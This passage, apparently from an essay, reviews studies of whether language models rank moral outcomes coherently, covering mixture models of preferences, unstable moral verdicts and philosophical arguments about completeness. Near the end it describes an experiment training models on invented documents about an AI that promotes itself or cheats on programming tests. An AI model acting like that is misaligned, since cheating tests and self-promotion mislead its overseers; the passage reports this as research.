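The limit also applies to only one prompt at a time. The weights describe how likely the model is to apply each outlook given that prompt, and a different prompt may change them. In the earlier example of the doctor and the patient, the model could be perfectly decisive in each conversation and still apply opposite rankings in the two.

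One model can give two consistent but very different rankings of moral wrongs. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. In one set of 21 comparisons, Grok 4.1's choices fit a ranking with physical harm as the worst wrong. When the researchers swapped the order of the two descriptions in every question, Grok's choices fit a different ranking, in which physical harm was the second least serious. This shows that a ranking found with one form of a question may not appear with another. It is poor evidence that Grok has two moral outlooks, because the order of the descriptions has no moral content.

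The pair itself may also determine the outlook. In the original example of the three school systems, the model applied equality to two comparisons and freedom of contract to the third. Its choices could form a cycle in which every majority was 100 per cent. Outlooks drawn at random with fixed weights can't produce such a cycle, because a ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in it. The three shares can therefore add up to no more than 2, and they can't all exceed two thirds. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, express the limit as

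P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

Choices that violate this inequality rule out a mixture with fixed weights, but the model could still have several outlooks and select one depending on the question.

### Testing for a single noisy ordering

In September 2026, Chawla and colleagues published a direct search for latent orderings in seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks. They had to decide which US city had the larger population, which isotope had the longer half-life, which joke was funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task used characters from the Moral Machine, with one person on each side so that the number of people could not affect the choice. The researchers presented all 1,225 pairs in each task in four wordings and both orders, and labelled the options with random letters.

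They first tested whether one ordering with random noise could explain the choices. For each model and task, they calculated each item's average win rate. They fitted a curve that predicts a choice from the gap between two items' win rates, requiring only that a wider gap never make the stronger item less likely to win. They used this curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, then measured how far the real and simulated answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that fixed scores with identical noise must satisfy.

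In nearly every case, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Different wordings might have produced different rankings, so the researchers repeated the test for each combination of wording and order. The excess remained. On the Moral Machine, its median across combinations ranged from 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS to 9.2 for OLMo 3. With so many answers, however, even a trivial excess can be statistically significant. Qwen 3.6 failed the test on city populations by only 0.02 percentage points.

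Fixing the order also has a drawback, because a bias towards the first option can make a model with a single ranking violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose that without this bias the model would choose x over y 77 per cent of the time, y over z 60 per cent and x over z 84 per cent, which satisfies the condition. If the fixed order always puts y before z and both before x, the bias could change these rates to 60, 77 and 69 per cent, which violate it. Combining both orders cancels a constant bias, but the combined data also mix the four wordings. Together, the two versions of the test make a single ordering with identical noise unlikely, though neither avoids both the order bias and the mixing of wordings. A single ordering could also fail the test if the noise were larger for some items than for others.

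### Fitting a mixture

To find out whether several orderings explain the choices better, Chawla and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats each answer as the result of three steps:

1. Draw one component from a set of up to five, each with its own weight and its own score for every item.
2. With a probability specific to that component, ignore the scores and flip a coin. This allows for models that refuse to choose or say they are picking at random.
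3. Otherwise, choose x over y with a probability that depends on the gap between their scores in that component.

The final step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of Thurstone's. If component *k* has weight π*ₖ*, coin-flip probability α*ₖ* and scores θ*ₖ*, then

P(x over y) = Σ*ₖ* π*ₖ* [ α*ₖ*/2 + (1 − α*ₖ*) σ(θ*ₖ*(x) − θ*ₖ*(y)) ],

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The fitting procedure favours explanations with few components.

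The researchers summarise the weights as an effective number of components. This number is 1 if one component has all the weight, 2 if two share it equally, and about 1.4 if they split it 90–10. The table lists the models from smallest to largest, and a dagger marks fits the researchers flag as unreliable.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49† | 4.86 | 1.00 |
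| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64† | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97† |

The same procedure gave 2.57 components for human decisions in the Moral Machine. The largest, with a weight of 59 per cent, favours sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Another, with 26 per cent, favours sparing doctors, executives and other high-status people who obey the law, and sacrificing children and pregnant women. The researchers do not describe the remaining component, with 15 per cent, in detail.

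Gemma 4 31B has a single component, which resembles the largest human one (rank correlation 0.68). It shows no sign of the outlook that protects high-status people. If Gemma learned from writers as divided as these respondents, it would be coherent because one outlook dominates, not because it reconciled the different outlooks. This would not establish whether that dominance is arbitrary.

To check that the extra components were not just fitting noise, the researchers removed a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the removed choices. They repeated this until every pair had been removed once. In most cases, the mixture predicted the choices at least as well as a single ordering, with or without coin flips. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives.

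For jokes and city populations, the gain was small or absent. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the models having close to one component on those tasks, but this conflicts with their own counts, in which five of the seven models had clearly more than one component for jokes and four did for city populations. The extra components may therefore describe the choices they were fitted to without helping much to predict choices between new pairs.

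### Are the components moral outlooks?

The results for facts are a problem for any moral interpretation. Denver is the nineteenth largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 ranked it third of the 50 cities in two components, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, and forty-first in its dominant component. Evidently a model can have several orderings even on a factual subject on which moral traditions do not differ.

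Chawla and colleagues attribute multiple orderings to conflicting values in the moral task and to confusion about particular items in the factual ones. This is plausible, but it relies on what we already know about the tasks, because the cause can't be inferred from the fitted components alone. Some of the moral components also seem to reflect confusion. One of Gemma 3's components protects pregnant women but sacrifices children in pushchairs, a combination few ethical views would support.

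The researchers acknowledge that they haven't yet confirmed that the components exist using evidence other than the models' choices. They suggest checking the components against the models' written reasoning or internal activity. They also say they can't distinguish several orderings from correlated noise, in which random shifts in two items' scores tend to coincide. Comparing items along more than one dimension could produce similar patterns.

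Simulated data with known components give some idea of how reliable the counts are. With one component, the procedure recovered the scores almost perfectly. With five, the maximum it allows, it still recovered the order of the items but not always their scores, and the smaller components were the least certain. DeepSeek-R1's count of 4.89 on the Moral Machine is therefore hard to interpret, since the true number could be higher or the fit could be poor. Recovery also failed when coin flips dominated and when many components had similar scores. The last condition matters for ethics because rival moral outlooks agree about many cases.

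A low count can be misleading too. In the 60–40 mixture of the egalitarian and libertarian rankings, the egalitarian choice wins 60 per cent of the time in every pair. The same would happen if the model flipped a coin for 80 per cent of its answers and followed the egalitarian ranking for the rest. Because the two explanations predict the same rate for every pair, more data of this kind could never distinguish them. The fitting procedure favours few components, so it would tend to report one ordering with a lot of noise. More generally, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that the conditions under which choices determine a unique solution are harder to establish for a mixture than for a single ordering.

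Gemma 4 31B's count of 1.00 therefore doesn't rule out an opposed minority, although the fitted share of coin flips would limit the minority's size. Gemma also failed the test for a single noisy ordering on the Moral Machine, by a median of 3.3 percentage points, so something in its choices remains unexplained, which may or may not be a second outlook.

The counts also don't establish a trend with model size. The number of components on the Moral Machine fell from 1.93 in Gemma 3 12B to 1.00 in Gemma 4 31B, but it barely changed between Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B, and models of intermediate size had the highest counts. All seven models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026, so the study can't show whether greater capability replaces several orderings with one.

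Song and colleagues found that twelve models chose less consistently between gambles when shown a record of their ten most recent choices. The majority choices fit one ranking in an average of 22.7 out of 30 conditions without the record and 11.1 with it. The number that fit some mixture of rankings also fell, from 26.4 to 16.7. One might expect a model that settles into an outlook once it has begun to apply one to become more consistent when it can see its earlier answers, so the result doesn't support the idea that models do this. However, these were fairly small models choosing between sums of money, and the record may have distracted them.

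### Moral trade-offs in commercial models

Wasson and colleagues tested larger and more widely used models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4. They presented all 21 pairs of their seven moral principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. They turned reasoning off and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" from each model's output instead of collecting repeated answers.

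In 60 per cent of the sets, the majority choices fit one ranking. Coin flips would produce a consistent ranking of seven principles only about once in 400 attempts. But the models were rarely decisive about every pair. Only 13 per cent of the sets both fit one ranking and had a majority of at least 90 per cent on every pair, and GPT-5.2 accounted for six of those eight sets.

Only 22 per cent fit any mixture of rankings with fixed weights. A model can fit a single ranking but no mixture, because the single-ranking test depends only on which option the model chooses more often, while the mixture test depends on the exact rates. Suppose a model always chooses x over y and y over z, but chooses x over z only half the time. The single ranking x-y-z fits its majorities, counting the tie as no violation. No mixture fits the exact rates, because every ranking that puts x above y and y above z must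 also put x above z. Conversely, if the rates are 60 per cent for x over y, 60 for y over z and 40 for x over z, the majorities form a cycle that no single ranking fits, but a mixture fits the rates.

The low figure also counts against the kind of mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted. Their components and coin flips all draw a ranking at random, so choices that fit no mixture of rankings can't fit their model exactly either. The same is true of the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used, since each draw of its utilities ranks the outcomes.

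However, the test is so strict that rates of 99, 99 and 97 per cent would fail it, although one ranking describes them very well. GPT-5.2 had six sets in which every majority was at least 90 per cent and agreed with one ranking, but only five of its sets fit a mixture, so at least one of those six must have failed. Each set also used only one order of presentation, so a strong bias towards one position could make a model with a single ranking fail.

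When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking and the mixture test. Their rankings were nearly the same, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least serious. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match any individual set. Wasson and colleagues conclude that the apparent order was a product of the averaging.

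Averaging can do so because it tends to pull probabilities towards 50 per cent, and any three rates between one third and two thirds automatically satisfy the mixture inequality. Similarly, when Song and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, more of the choices fit a mixture. But averaging over the two orders can also remove a bias and recover a real preference, as in Mazeika and colleagues' procedure. The combined ranking also averages over severity, so it can't show how much of its order was real.

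*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* studied the moral choices of 28 people. Each person's answers were compatible with one noisy ranking and also with a mixture of rankings, but a statistical comparison favoured the mixture. Having several moral rankings may therefore be ordinary in a person. The gap between these people and the five models is probably smaller than it looks, because tests on human answers must allow for sampling error, and the test on the models' exact probabilities did not allow for any.

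## Ranking outcomes and reasoning about morality

Even if a model followed a single ranking of outcomes in every context, this might not be the kind of coherence at issue. The fragmentation thesis is about concepts and premises, whereas a utility function contains only the ranking, not the reasons for it.

### A consistent chooser with inconsistent reasons

Suppose a town councillor ranks four policies on shop hours. Her first choice is for every shop to close on Sundays. Her second is to let owners set their own hours, provided that most open every day. Her third is a rule that forces every shop to open every day. Her last choice is to let owners set their own hours if most open only two days a week. She never departs from this order, so her preferences are complete and transitive.

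She prefers Sunday closing to the owners' free choice because God commanded a day of rest. She prefers free choice to compulsory opening because owners have a right to decide when they work. She prefers compulsory opening to the two-day week because residents are better off if they can buy what they need.

Each reason sounds reasonable on its own. But the owners' right also counts against Sunday closing, and the day of rest also counts against forcing shops to open on Sundays. If we ask her why the owners' right settles the second choice but not the other two, she can only say that this is how it seems to her.

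According to premise 1 of the argument from coherence, she can't have inherited a fragmented morality, because her preferences fit a ranking. But MacIntyre would consider her a good example of someone who has inherited one, because she takes her reasons from three different bodies of thought, and none of them gives her a way to decide when to switch to another.

A defender of the argument could answer that she is a pluralist. Perhaps she thinks that religious duties come first, and that property rights hold unless they leave residents badly served. Her three reasons would then belong to a single view. This is a fair reply, but her ranking of the four policies is the same whether or not it is true, so we could confirm it only by asking her when each consideration stops applying and checking her answers against new cases.

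Someone can also reason coherently about morality without ranking outcomes coherently. A convinced utilitarian who is bad at estimating consequences may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, although every choice rests on the same moral premise.

Consistency within one person also doesn't solve MacIntyre's original problem. According to the online *Review of After Virtue (3rd edition) by Alasdair MacIntyre*, he reads the political philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick as starting from different principles, Rawls from equality with respect to needs and Nozick from equality with respect to entitlement. Even if each applied his principle with perfect consistency, there would still be no way to decide between them.

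### Utility and emotivism

MacIntyre also argues that utility is a fiction. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, wanted to settle moral questions by adding up pleasures and subtracting pains. MacIntyre replies that pleasures are too unlike one another to add. Drinking Guinness and swimming at a beach give different kinds of pleasure, and there is no scale on which to weigh the happiness of a monk's life against that of a soldier's. On his view, someone who claims that a policy maximises utility appears to report a measurement, but no such quantity exists. He also considers natural rights a fiction, and the *Review of After Virtue (3rd edition) by Alasdair MacIntyre* notes that he compares believing in them to believing in witches and unicorns.

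*The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre*, an essay in the magazine First Things, quotes MacIntyre as saying that to believe in a quantitative scale for human goods is to believe that we can assess them much as a market prices commodities.

This objection does not apply directly to the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. They calculated those utilities from models' choices, so they didn't have to assume that a kayak and a fall in poverty contain different amounts of one substance. Bentham's utility, if it had existed, would have been a reason to choose one outcome over another, but the fitted utilities can't justify the choices they were calculated from. If someone asks why a model prefers public clinics to lower taxes, answering that public clinics have a higher utility only repeats that the model tends to choose them.

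Emotivism is the theory that moral judgments only express the speaker's attitudes and serve to influence other people's. MacIntyre thinks it is wrong about what moral words mean but describes rather well how people use them once they have lost shared standards. In a passage that First Things quotes, he jokes that some modern philosopher would have explained the Polynesian word "taboo" as "I disapprove of this; do so as well."

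Emotivism is compatible with orderly attitudes. A person's approval of equality could outweigh their approval of liberty by the same margin in every case. MacIntyre, summarising Nietzsche, writes that if morality is only an expression of will, "my morality can only be what my will creates". A determined will could create a very consistent morality. High utility-model accuracy therefore fits someone whose moral views only express settled attitudes as well as it fits someone with rational grounds for her views.

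### Stable trade-offs as an implicit outlook

Demanding reasons from a model may seem unfair, since people can follow rules they cannot state. Most native speakers of English use "the" and "a" correctly but could not explain how. An experienced judge may pass sentences in a stable pattern that a colleague can describe before she can. Similarly, if a model traded equality against liberty at a steady rate in questions about hospitals, schools and housing, it would be natural to say it had a view about how much each matters, even if its essays on the subject were muddled. Mazeika and colleagues present their project as a way to find out whether models merely parrot opinions or have values that shape their decisions.

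MacIntyre could not simply dismiss this reply, because his own theory gives the character that people develop within a practice priority over rules. Someone can be a good architect, for example, without having a theory of architecture. He gives rules a lesser place partly because any list of them will have too many exceptions.

But the reply works only if the trade-offs depend on features of the outcomes and extend to new cases. A random ranking of 500 outcomes can be stable, but it implies nothing about where a 501st belongs. There is some evidence that models' trade-offs do depend on such features and extend to new cases. Zhou and Ackerman found that models almost always preferred to save more members of the same group, which suggests that they respond in general to how many are saved.

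An implicit outlook of this kind would be evidence against the disposition claim, which is about how the model tends to respond. It would not answer MacIntyre, because a practice also has shared standards for judging success. If an architect's building falls down, everyone can see that she made a mistake, but no comparable failure would show that a model trades equality against liberty at the wrong rate.

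### Equal or incomparable options

A complete ranking also requires that every two options be comparable. MacIntyre's incommensurability is between premises, but other philosophers have argued that options themselves can lack a common measure. Their best-known argument is the small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have both developed. Take someone choosing between a career in music and a career in law:

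1. She prefers neither career to the other.
2. She prefers the music career with an extra $500 a year to the same music career without it.
3. If the two original careers were equally good, the improved music career would be better than law.
4. But the extra $500 doesn't settle the matter, and she still prefers neither.
5. So the two original careers were not equally good.

Step 3 follows from transitivity, since anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. Raz takes this pattern as the sign that two options are incommensurable. Chang agrees that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but thinks they may still be comparable through a fourth relation, which she calls parity. On either view, completeness fails, because it requires that one option be better or that the two be equal.

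A critic can object that one career is better, or that the two are exactly equal, and the chooser doesn't know it. Her preferences are incomplete even if the critic is right, so the argument is stronger as a claim about preferences than as a claim about value.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley calls this a preferential gap in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023, posted as EJT). His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone with no preference between them might still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. But someone choosing between two pots of ten dollars each would prefer whichever pot gained a dollar.

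Data from a single pair cannot show whether a model is exactly indifferent between the two careers or cannot compare them. If it picks at random, it will choose music half the time either way, and a Thurstonian fit will give the careers equal means.

Adding bonuses could distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, but one small bonus isn't enough, because noise can also hide its effect. Suppose one model regards the careers as equal but chooses noisily, so it picks music 84 per cent of the time when music pays an extra $1,000 a year. Another has a preferential gap and picks at random until the bonus exceeds $1,200.

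| Bonus for music | Equal, with noise | Preferential gap |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 50% |
| $250 | 60% | 50% |
| $500 | 69% | 50% |
| $1,000 | 84% | 50% |
| $1,500 | 93% | 100% |

Under the noisy model, the first few dollars change the rate most, whereas under the gap model the rate stays flat and then jumps. Twenty answers would be too few to distinguish these patterns, because the standard error of a 50–50 share would be 11 percentage points. With 400 answers it falls to 2.5 points, which is small enough to tell 50 per cent from 60.

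A model that habitually answers "A" whenever a choice is close would produce the same flat stretch, so researchers would have to examine each order of the options separately. The method also fails if the model fills gaps in its preferences with a fixed rule, such as always choosing the better-paid career.

There is some evidence that models do fill gaps in this way. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a description of preferences that left some comparisons undetermined. In a task about bundles of items, two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they got every matching comparison right when the description determined the answer. Rewriting the description in ordinary language made no difference. The paper attributes the answers to a "lexicographic default", which normally means letting the most important item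 decide and ignoring the rest. The test was about reasoning from given preferences, and models may treat their own differently. But it shows that a definite answer need not reflect a definite preference.

Even if people's preferences are incomplete, a complete model might be an adequate approximation, provided that people depart from it only at random. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) considers this defence but argues that the departures are not purely random, because preferences shift systematically with how the options are presented. Such shifts in a language model would be worth studying because they might show which outlook a given presentation favours.

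### Whether rationality requires completeness

If rationality required completeness, a model with fewer gaps would at least be more rational. Writers on AI safety have often made the similar claim that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

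Thornley argues that none of the theorems people cite proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, shows that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. It contains nothing about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does mention them, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

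That leaves the money pump, a series of trades that makes an agent worse off by its own standards. Thornley discusses one that Chang suggested. An agent with a gap between the egg and the album can take the egg with a dollar or move on to a choice between the album and the egg alone. Since it doesn't prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, it may move on. Since it doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, it may then take the egg, ending up a dollar worse off than if it had taken the first offer.

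But the agent's preferences never force it to do this. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. For example, after declining the egg with a dollar, it takes the album. Thornley shows that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

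Under this policy, two agents with the same preferences may face the same choice between the album and the plain egg, yet one may be barred from taking the egg because of something it declined earlier. A critic could call this irrational in itself, since economists usually advise ignoring the past. But the agent avoids the loss and gives up nothing it prefers, so the money pump alone does not show that the gaps in its preferences are a defect.

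The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has used money-pump arguments to defend all four axioms as requirements of rationality. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for three of them, including transitivity, assume the fourth, completeness. If completeness is optional, those arguments are somewhat weaker too, although there may be other reasons to avoid cyclic preferences.

For the argument from coherence, then, greater decisiveness is not automatically an improvement. A model that sometimes treated equality and liberty as impossible to rank would score lower than one that always chose, but it might represent its sources more faithfully.

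### Verdicts on everyday conflicts

Studies of moral verdicts are closer than rankings to what MacIntyre was discussing, especially if they also examine the model's reasons. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe what they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B) judged whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, and explained why.

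Another model then rewrote each story in eleven ways meant to preserve the conflict. Some changes were trivial, such as a sentence about the weather. Others added a persuasive remark, retold the story in the third person, or removed the forum's usual expressions. The researchers also tested changes to the instructions on a smaller sample. In all, the models made 129,156 judgments of the rewritten stories.

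| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial edit | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remark | 10.8% |
| Different point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, free advice | 55.0% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the effect of trivial edits as noise, because the models gave different verdicts on 8.3 per cent of the original stories when asked three times. That comparison is a little generous. The 8.3 per cent counts every story on which any of the three answers differed, and a single new answer would differ from the majority less often. Trivial edits therefore probably had a small effect of their own. The effect of point of view is much larger and can't be noise.

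In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one in the original version. When the story ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three models switched to blaming him. Claude called him "paternalistic", and DeepSeek said he should have respected her autonomy. But her autonomy was at stake in the original version too. The models seem to have chosen reasons to fit their verdicts, although the man's confident tone may also be slight evidence about how he behaved.

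Models blamed everyone or no one in 20.5 per cent of cases when they had to explain before giving a verdict, compared with 15.2 per cent when they gave the verdict first. Four models trained to reason at length still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the explanations are rationalisations that depend on the verdict, not reliable accounts of how the model reached it.

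The figures for instructions should be discounted somewhat. The smaller sample contained equal numbers of the four verdicts, so it overrepresented shared blame and no blame, the verdicts that change most easily. When the advice was free-form, a model had to infer the verdict from the text, and two human annotators agreed on only 66 per cent of such cases. The researchers also acknowledge that rewriting a story in the third person can change how deliberate an action seems.

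These results show that the models' moral verdicts are less stable than their rankings of outcomes. This instability is consistent with inherited fragmentation, because forum confessions and third-person case studies are different kinds of writing and may carry different moral expectations. But a change in verdict doesn't show that the model's premises changed, and the study did not compare larger and smaller versions of the same model.

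### Reasons in larger and smaller models

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) did compare models of different sizes. They gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models and had other language models classify the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The stages run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86 per cent of the models' answers, compared with about 20 per cent in human adults. Larger models scored higher, but size explained only 5 per cent of the variation.

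A model could reason at uniformly high stages and still justify its answers inconsistently. One answer could appeal to an absolute right and the next to a duty to everyone's welfare, and both could count as principled. Kasat and colleagues also report that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fit a lower stage. The mismatch was largest in medium-sized models and smallest in the largest reasoning models. This is the closest thing to evidence that justification becomes more coherent with scale. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend either choice in a dilemma at any stage, so it is unclear what it means for a choice itself to fit a stage.

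Capability had a different effect in a study of 640 dilemmas about which of two groups a self-driving car should save. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, sorted the models' reasons into consequentialist ones, such as saving the most lives, and deontological ones, such as treating everyone equally. The overall balance did not change significantly with MMLU score, but more capable models gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size and more deontological reasons when the groups were the same size.

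A single principle can produce both kinds of reason, so this need not be a sharper switch between rival theories. Someone who believes that every life counts equally will save the larger group, and will refuse to favour a doctor over a homeless person when the numbers are the same.

Another result is harder to reconcile with a single principle. Given the same dilemmas, models offered mostly deontological reasons when they reasoned before choosing, and mostly consequentialist ones when they chose first and explained afterwards. This resembles the councillor's habit of finding a different kind of reason for each occasion.

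*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) looked for such changes within a single answer. Models reasoned in four steps, and another model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories. The leading theory changed in 57.7 per cent of transitions between steps for GPT-5, 56.7 per cent for Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and 55.4 per cent for Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). Fewer than a fifth of the answers kept one leading theory throughout. GPT-5 was by far the most accurate of the three on one of the benchmarks, but it did not keep to one theory more consistently than the others.

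The leading theory often had only about 35 of the 100 points, so a slight change of emphasis could count as a switch. The prompt also asked for several perspectives at the third step, which may have encouraged switching. Still, the models were more consistent than chance. If the leading theory at each step were random, it would change 80 per cent of the time, and fewer than 1 per cent of answers would keep the same one throughout.

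In a separate experiment on six OpenAI models, accuracy on moral questions fell from 60.8 to 53.4 per cent when the models had to use a single moral theory. Huang and colleagues take this as support for combining theories. But accuracy was measured as agreement with human answers. If ordinary moral opinion is itself a mixture of theories, a model that mixes theories will match it better, whether or not the mixture is defensible.

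Of these studies, only *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) checks for outright contradictions between justifications. It gave three small models different versions of the same scenario, each worded to suggest one ethical school, then translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. The highest rate of conflict, for duty-based questions about lying to a mother with dementia, was 78 per cent, but that was only seven of nine pairs. One version stressed the duty to tell the truth and another the duty to protect her, so the questions themselves encouraged opposing answers. In one worked example, the supposed inconsistency is only that two answers make the morality of the lie depend on different considerations.

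The smallest of the three models, Mistral with 7 billion parameters, had the fewest conflicts across the duty-based and utilitarian questions, but three models are too few to establish a trend. A stronger test would take the premise a model offers in one case, construct a second case in which that premise favours the opposite choice, and check whether the model follows the premise or explains why it no longer applies. Repeating this test across several sizes of one model family would show whether justifications, like rankings, become more consistent as models get larger.

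## Whether the unification is arbitrary

On the arbitrary unification view, larger models do follow a single ranking, but nothing in their sources justifies it. A ranking can be arbitrary in at least three ways, and evidence against one may not count against the others. It is accidental if the same sources could just as easily have produced a different ranking, unendorsed if no group of writers in the corpus holds it, and unreasoned if it has no support in anything those writers accept.

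If a developer tosses a coin to decide whether a model will favour equality or freedom of contract in disputes about private medicine, the resulting ranking is accidental, but plenty of people hold it and can argue for it. If training instead always settles on a compromise that depends on how many pages favour each side, the result isn't accidental, because the same corpus would produce it every time, but it may be a view that nobody holds. A prejudice that most writers share wouldn't be accidental either, but there might still be no good reason for it.

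### Convergence between models

If the ranking were accidental, we would expect models from different developers to rank outcomes differently. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models agree more. The cosine similarity between the utilities of each pair of 21 models rose with capability, even across developers. They also grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and measured how much the five disagreed about each outcome. The average disagreement fell almost in a straight line as scores rose (a correlation of −0.98).

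That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because neighbouring groups share most of their members, which smooths the trend. Some of the trend may also come from the weaker models' inconsistency. If measuring a weak model twice gave two sets of utilities with a correlation of only 0.5, two such models would have a correlation of about 0.5 with each other even if they shared the same underlying ranking. Larger models may only have become better at expressing a ranking that smaller ones already shared.

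The most capable models agree in their preferences, which suggests that the agreement is not an accident. A more serious difficulty is that few of the outcomes they ranked are moral ones, and any model that has learned what people generally want will prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact.

Mazeika and colleagues' list of 150 US policy proposals is a better test. They used Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) to simulate the utilities of more than 30 politicians and party averages for these proposals, and compared them with the models' utilities. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. One direction, which separates left from right, accounted for 74 per cent of the variation, and the next for 9 per cent. The models formed a tight cluster, although they came from companies as different as OpenAI, xAI, Meta and the Chinese firm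 Alibaba. The researchers note that this fits earlier reports of a left-leaning bias.

Politicians disagree a great deal, so differences between models may look small on a map that includes both. The map also leaves out 17 per cent of the variation. Even so, the models would be unlikely to sit so close together if each developer had chosen independently and at random.

Chawla and colleagues report that GPT-OSS's overall ranking on the Moral Machine dilemmas is similar to those of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. These three models are the largest of the seven tested, and each comes from a different company. Agreement was more uneven among the smaller models. The correlation between the overall rankings of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B was only 0.06, although both come from Google. This pattern fits the idea that models converge as they become more capable, but the researchers published the comparison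 for selected pairs only. Models with similar overall rankings can also have different underlying preferences, since some of the latent orderings in Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS conflict with each other.

### Pretraining or post-training

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models converge because they learn from overlapping pretraining data. They argue by analogy that large models may come to represent values in similar ways, as they do with facts. If this is right, the data largely determines the ranking, and a developer who started again with the same data would get much the same result.

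Similar post-training could also explain the convergence. Developers want much the same kind of assistant, may give similar instructions to the people who judge its answers, and sometimes train new models on the output of existing ones. If post-training is the cause, developers who wanted a different kind of assistant could have produced a different ranking from the same corpus. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare base models with their post-trained versions.

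*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?* by Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reports an early comparison of base and post-trained models. They asked about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and checked whether a model's answers stayed similar across paraphrases, translations and question formats. Base models were more consistent than post-trained ones, and their consistency was equal across most topics. Post-trained models, like the human participants, were less consistent on some topics, such as euthanasia, than on others, such as women's rights.

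This suggests that post-training isn't the only source of consistency. But a model can give similar answers to similar questions without having a transitive ranking, and a model evenly divided on every question would also give similar answers throughout. The models in that study are also several generations old.

Newer evidence points the other way, though less directly. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, studied what happens when researchers train a model on invented documents to change what it believes. The usual shortcut is to train the finished assistant. Nutter and colleagues instead trained the base model on the documents, recorded how its parameters changed, and added those changes to the assistant's parameters. They call this grafting:

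grafted model = assistant + (base model after the documents − base model).

In the main experiments, the documents described an AI system with an odd habit, such as promoting itself or cheating on programming tests. The researchers then measured decisiveness over 500 unrelated items, using probabilities from a fitted Thurstonian model. Their scale runs from 0, where every choice is 50–50, to 100, where every choice is certain.

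| Model | Unmodified | Assistant trained on the documents | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14 billion) | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion) | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

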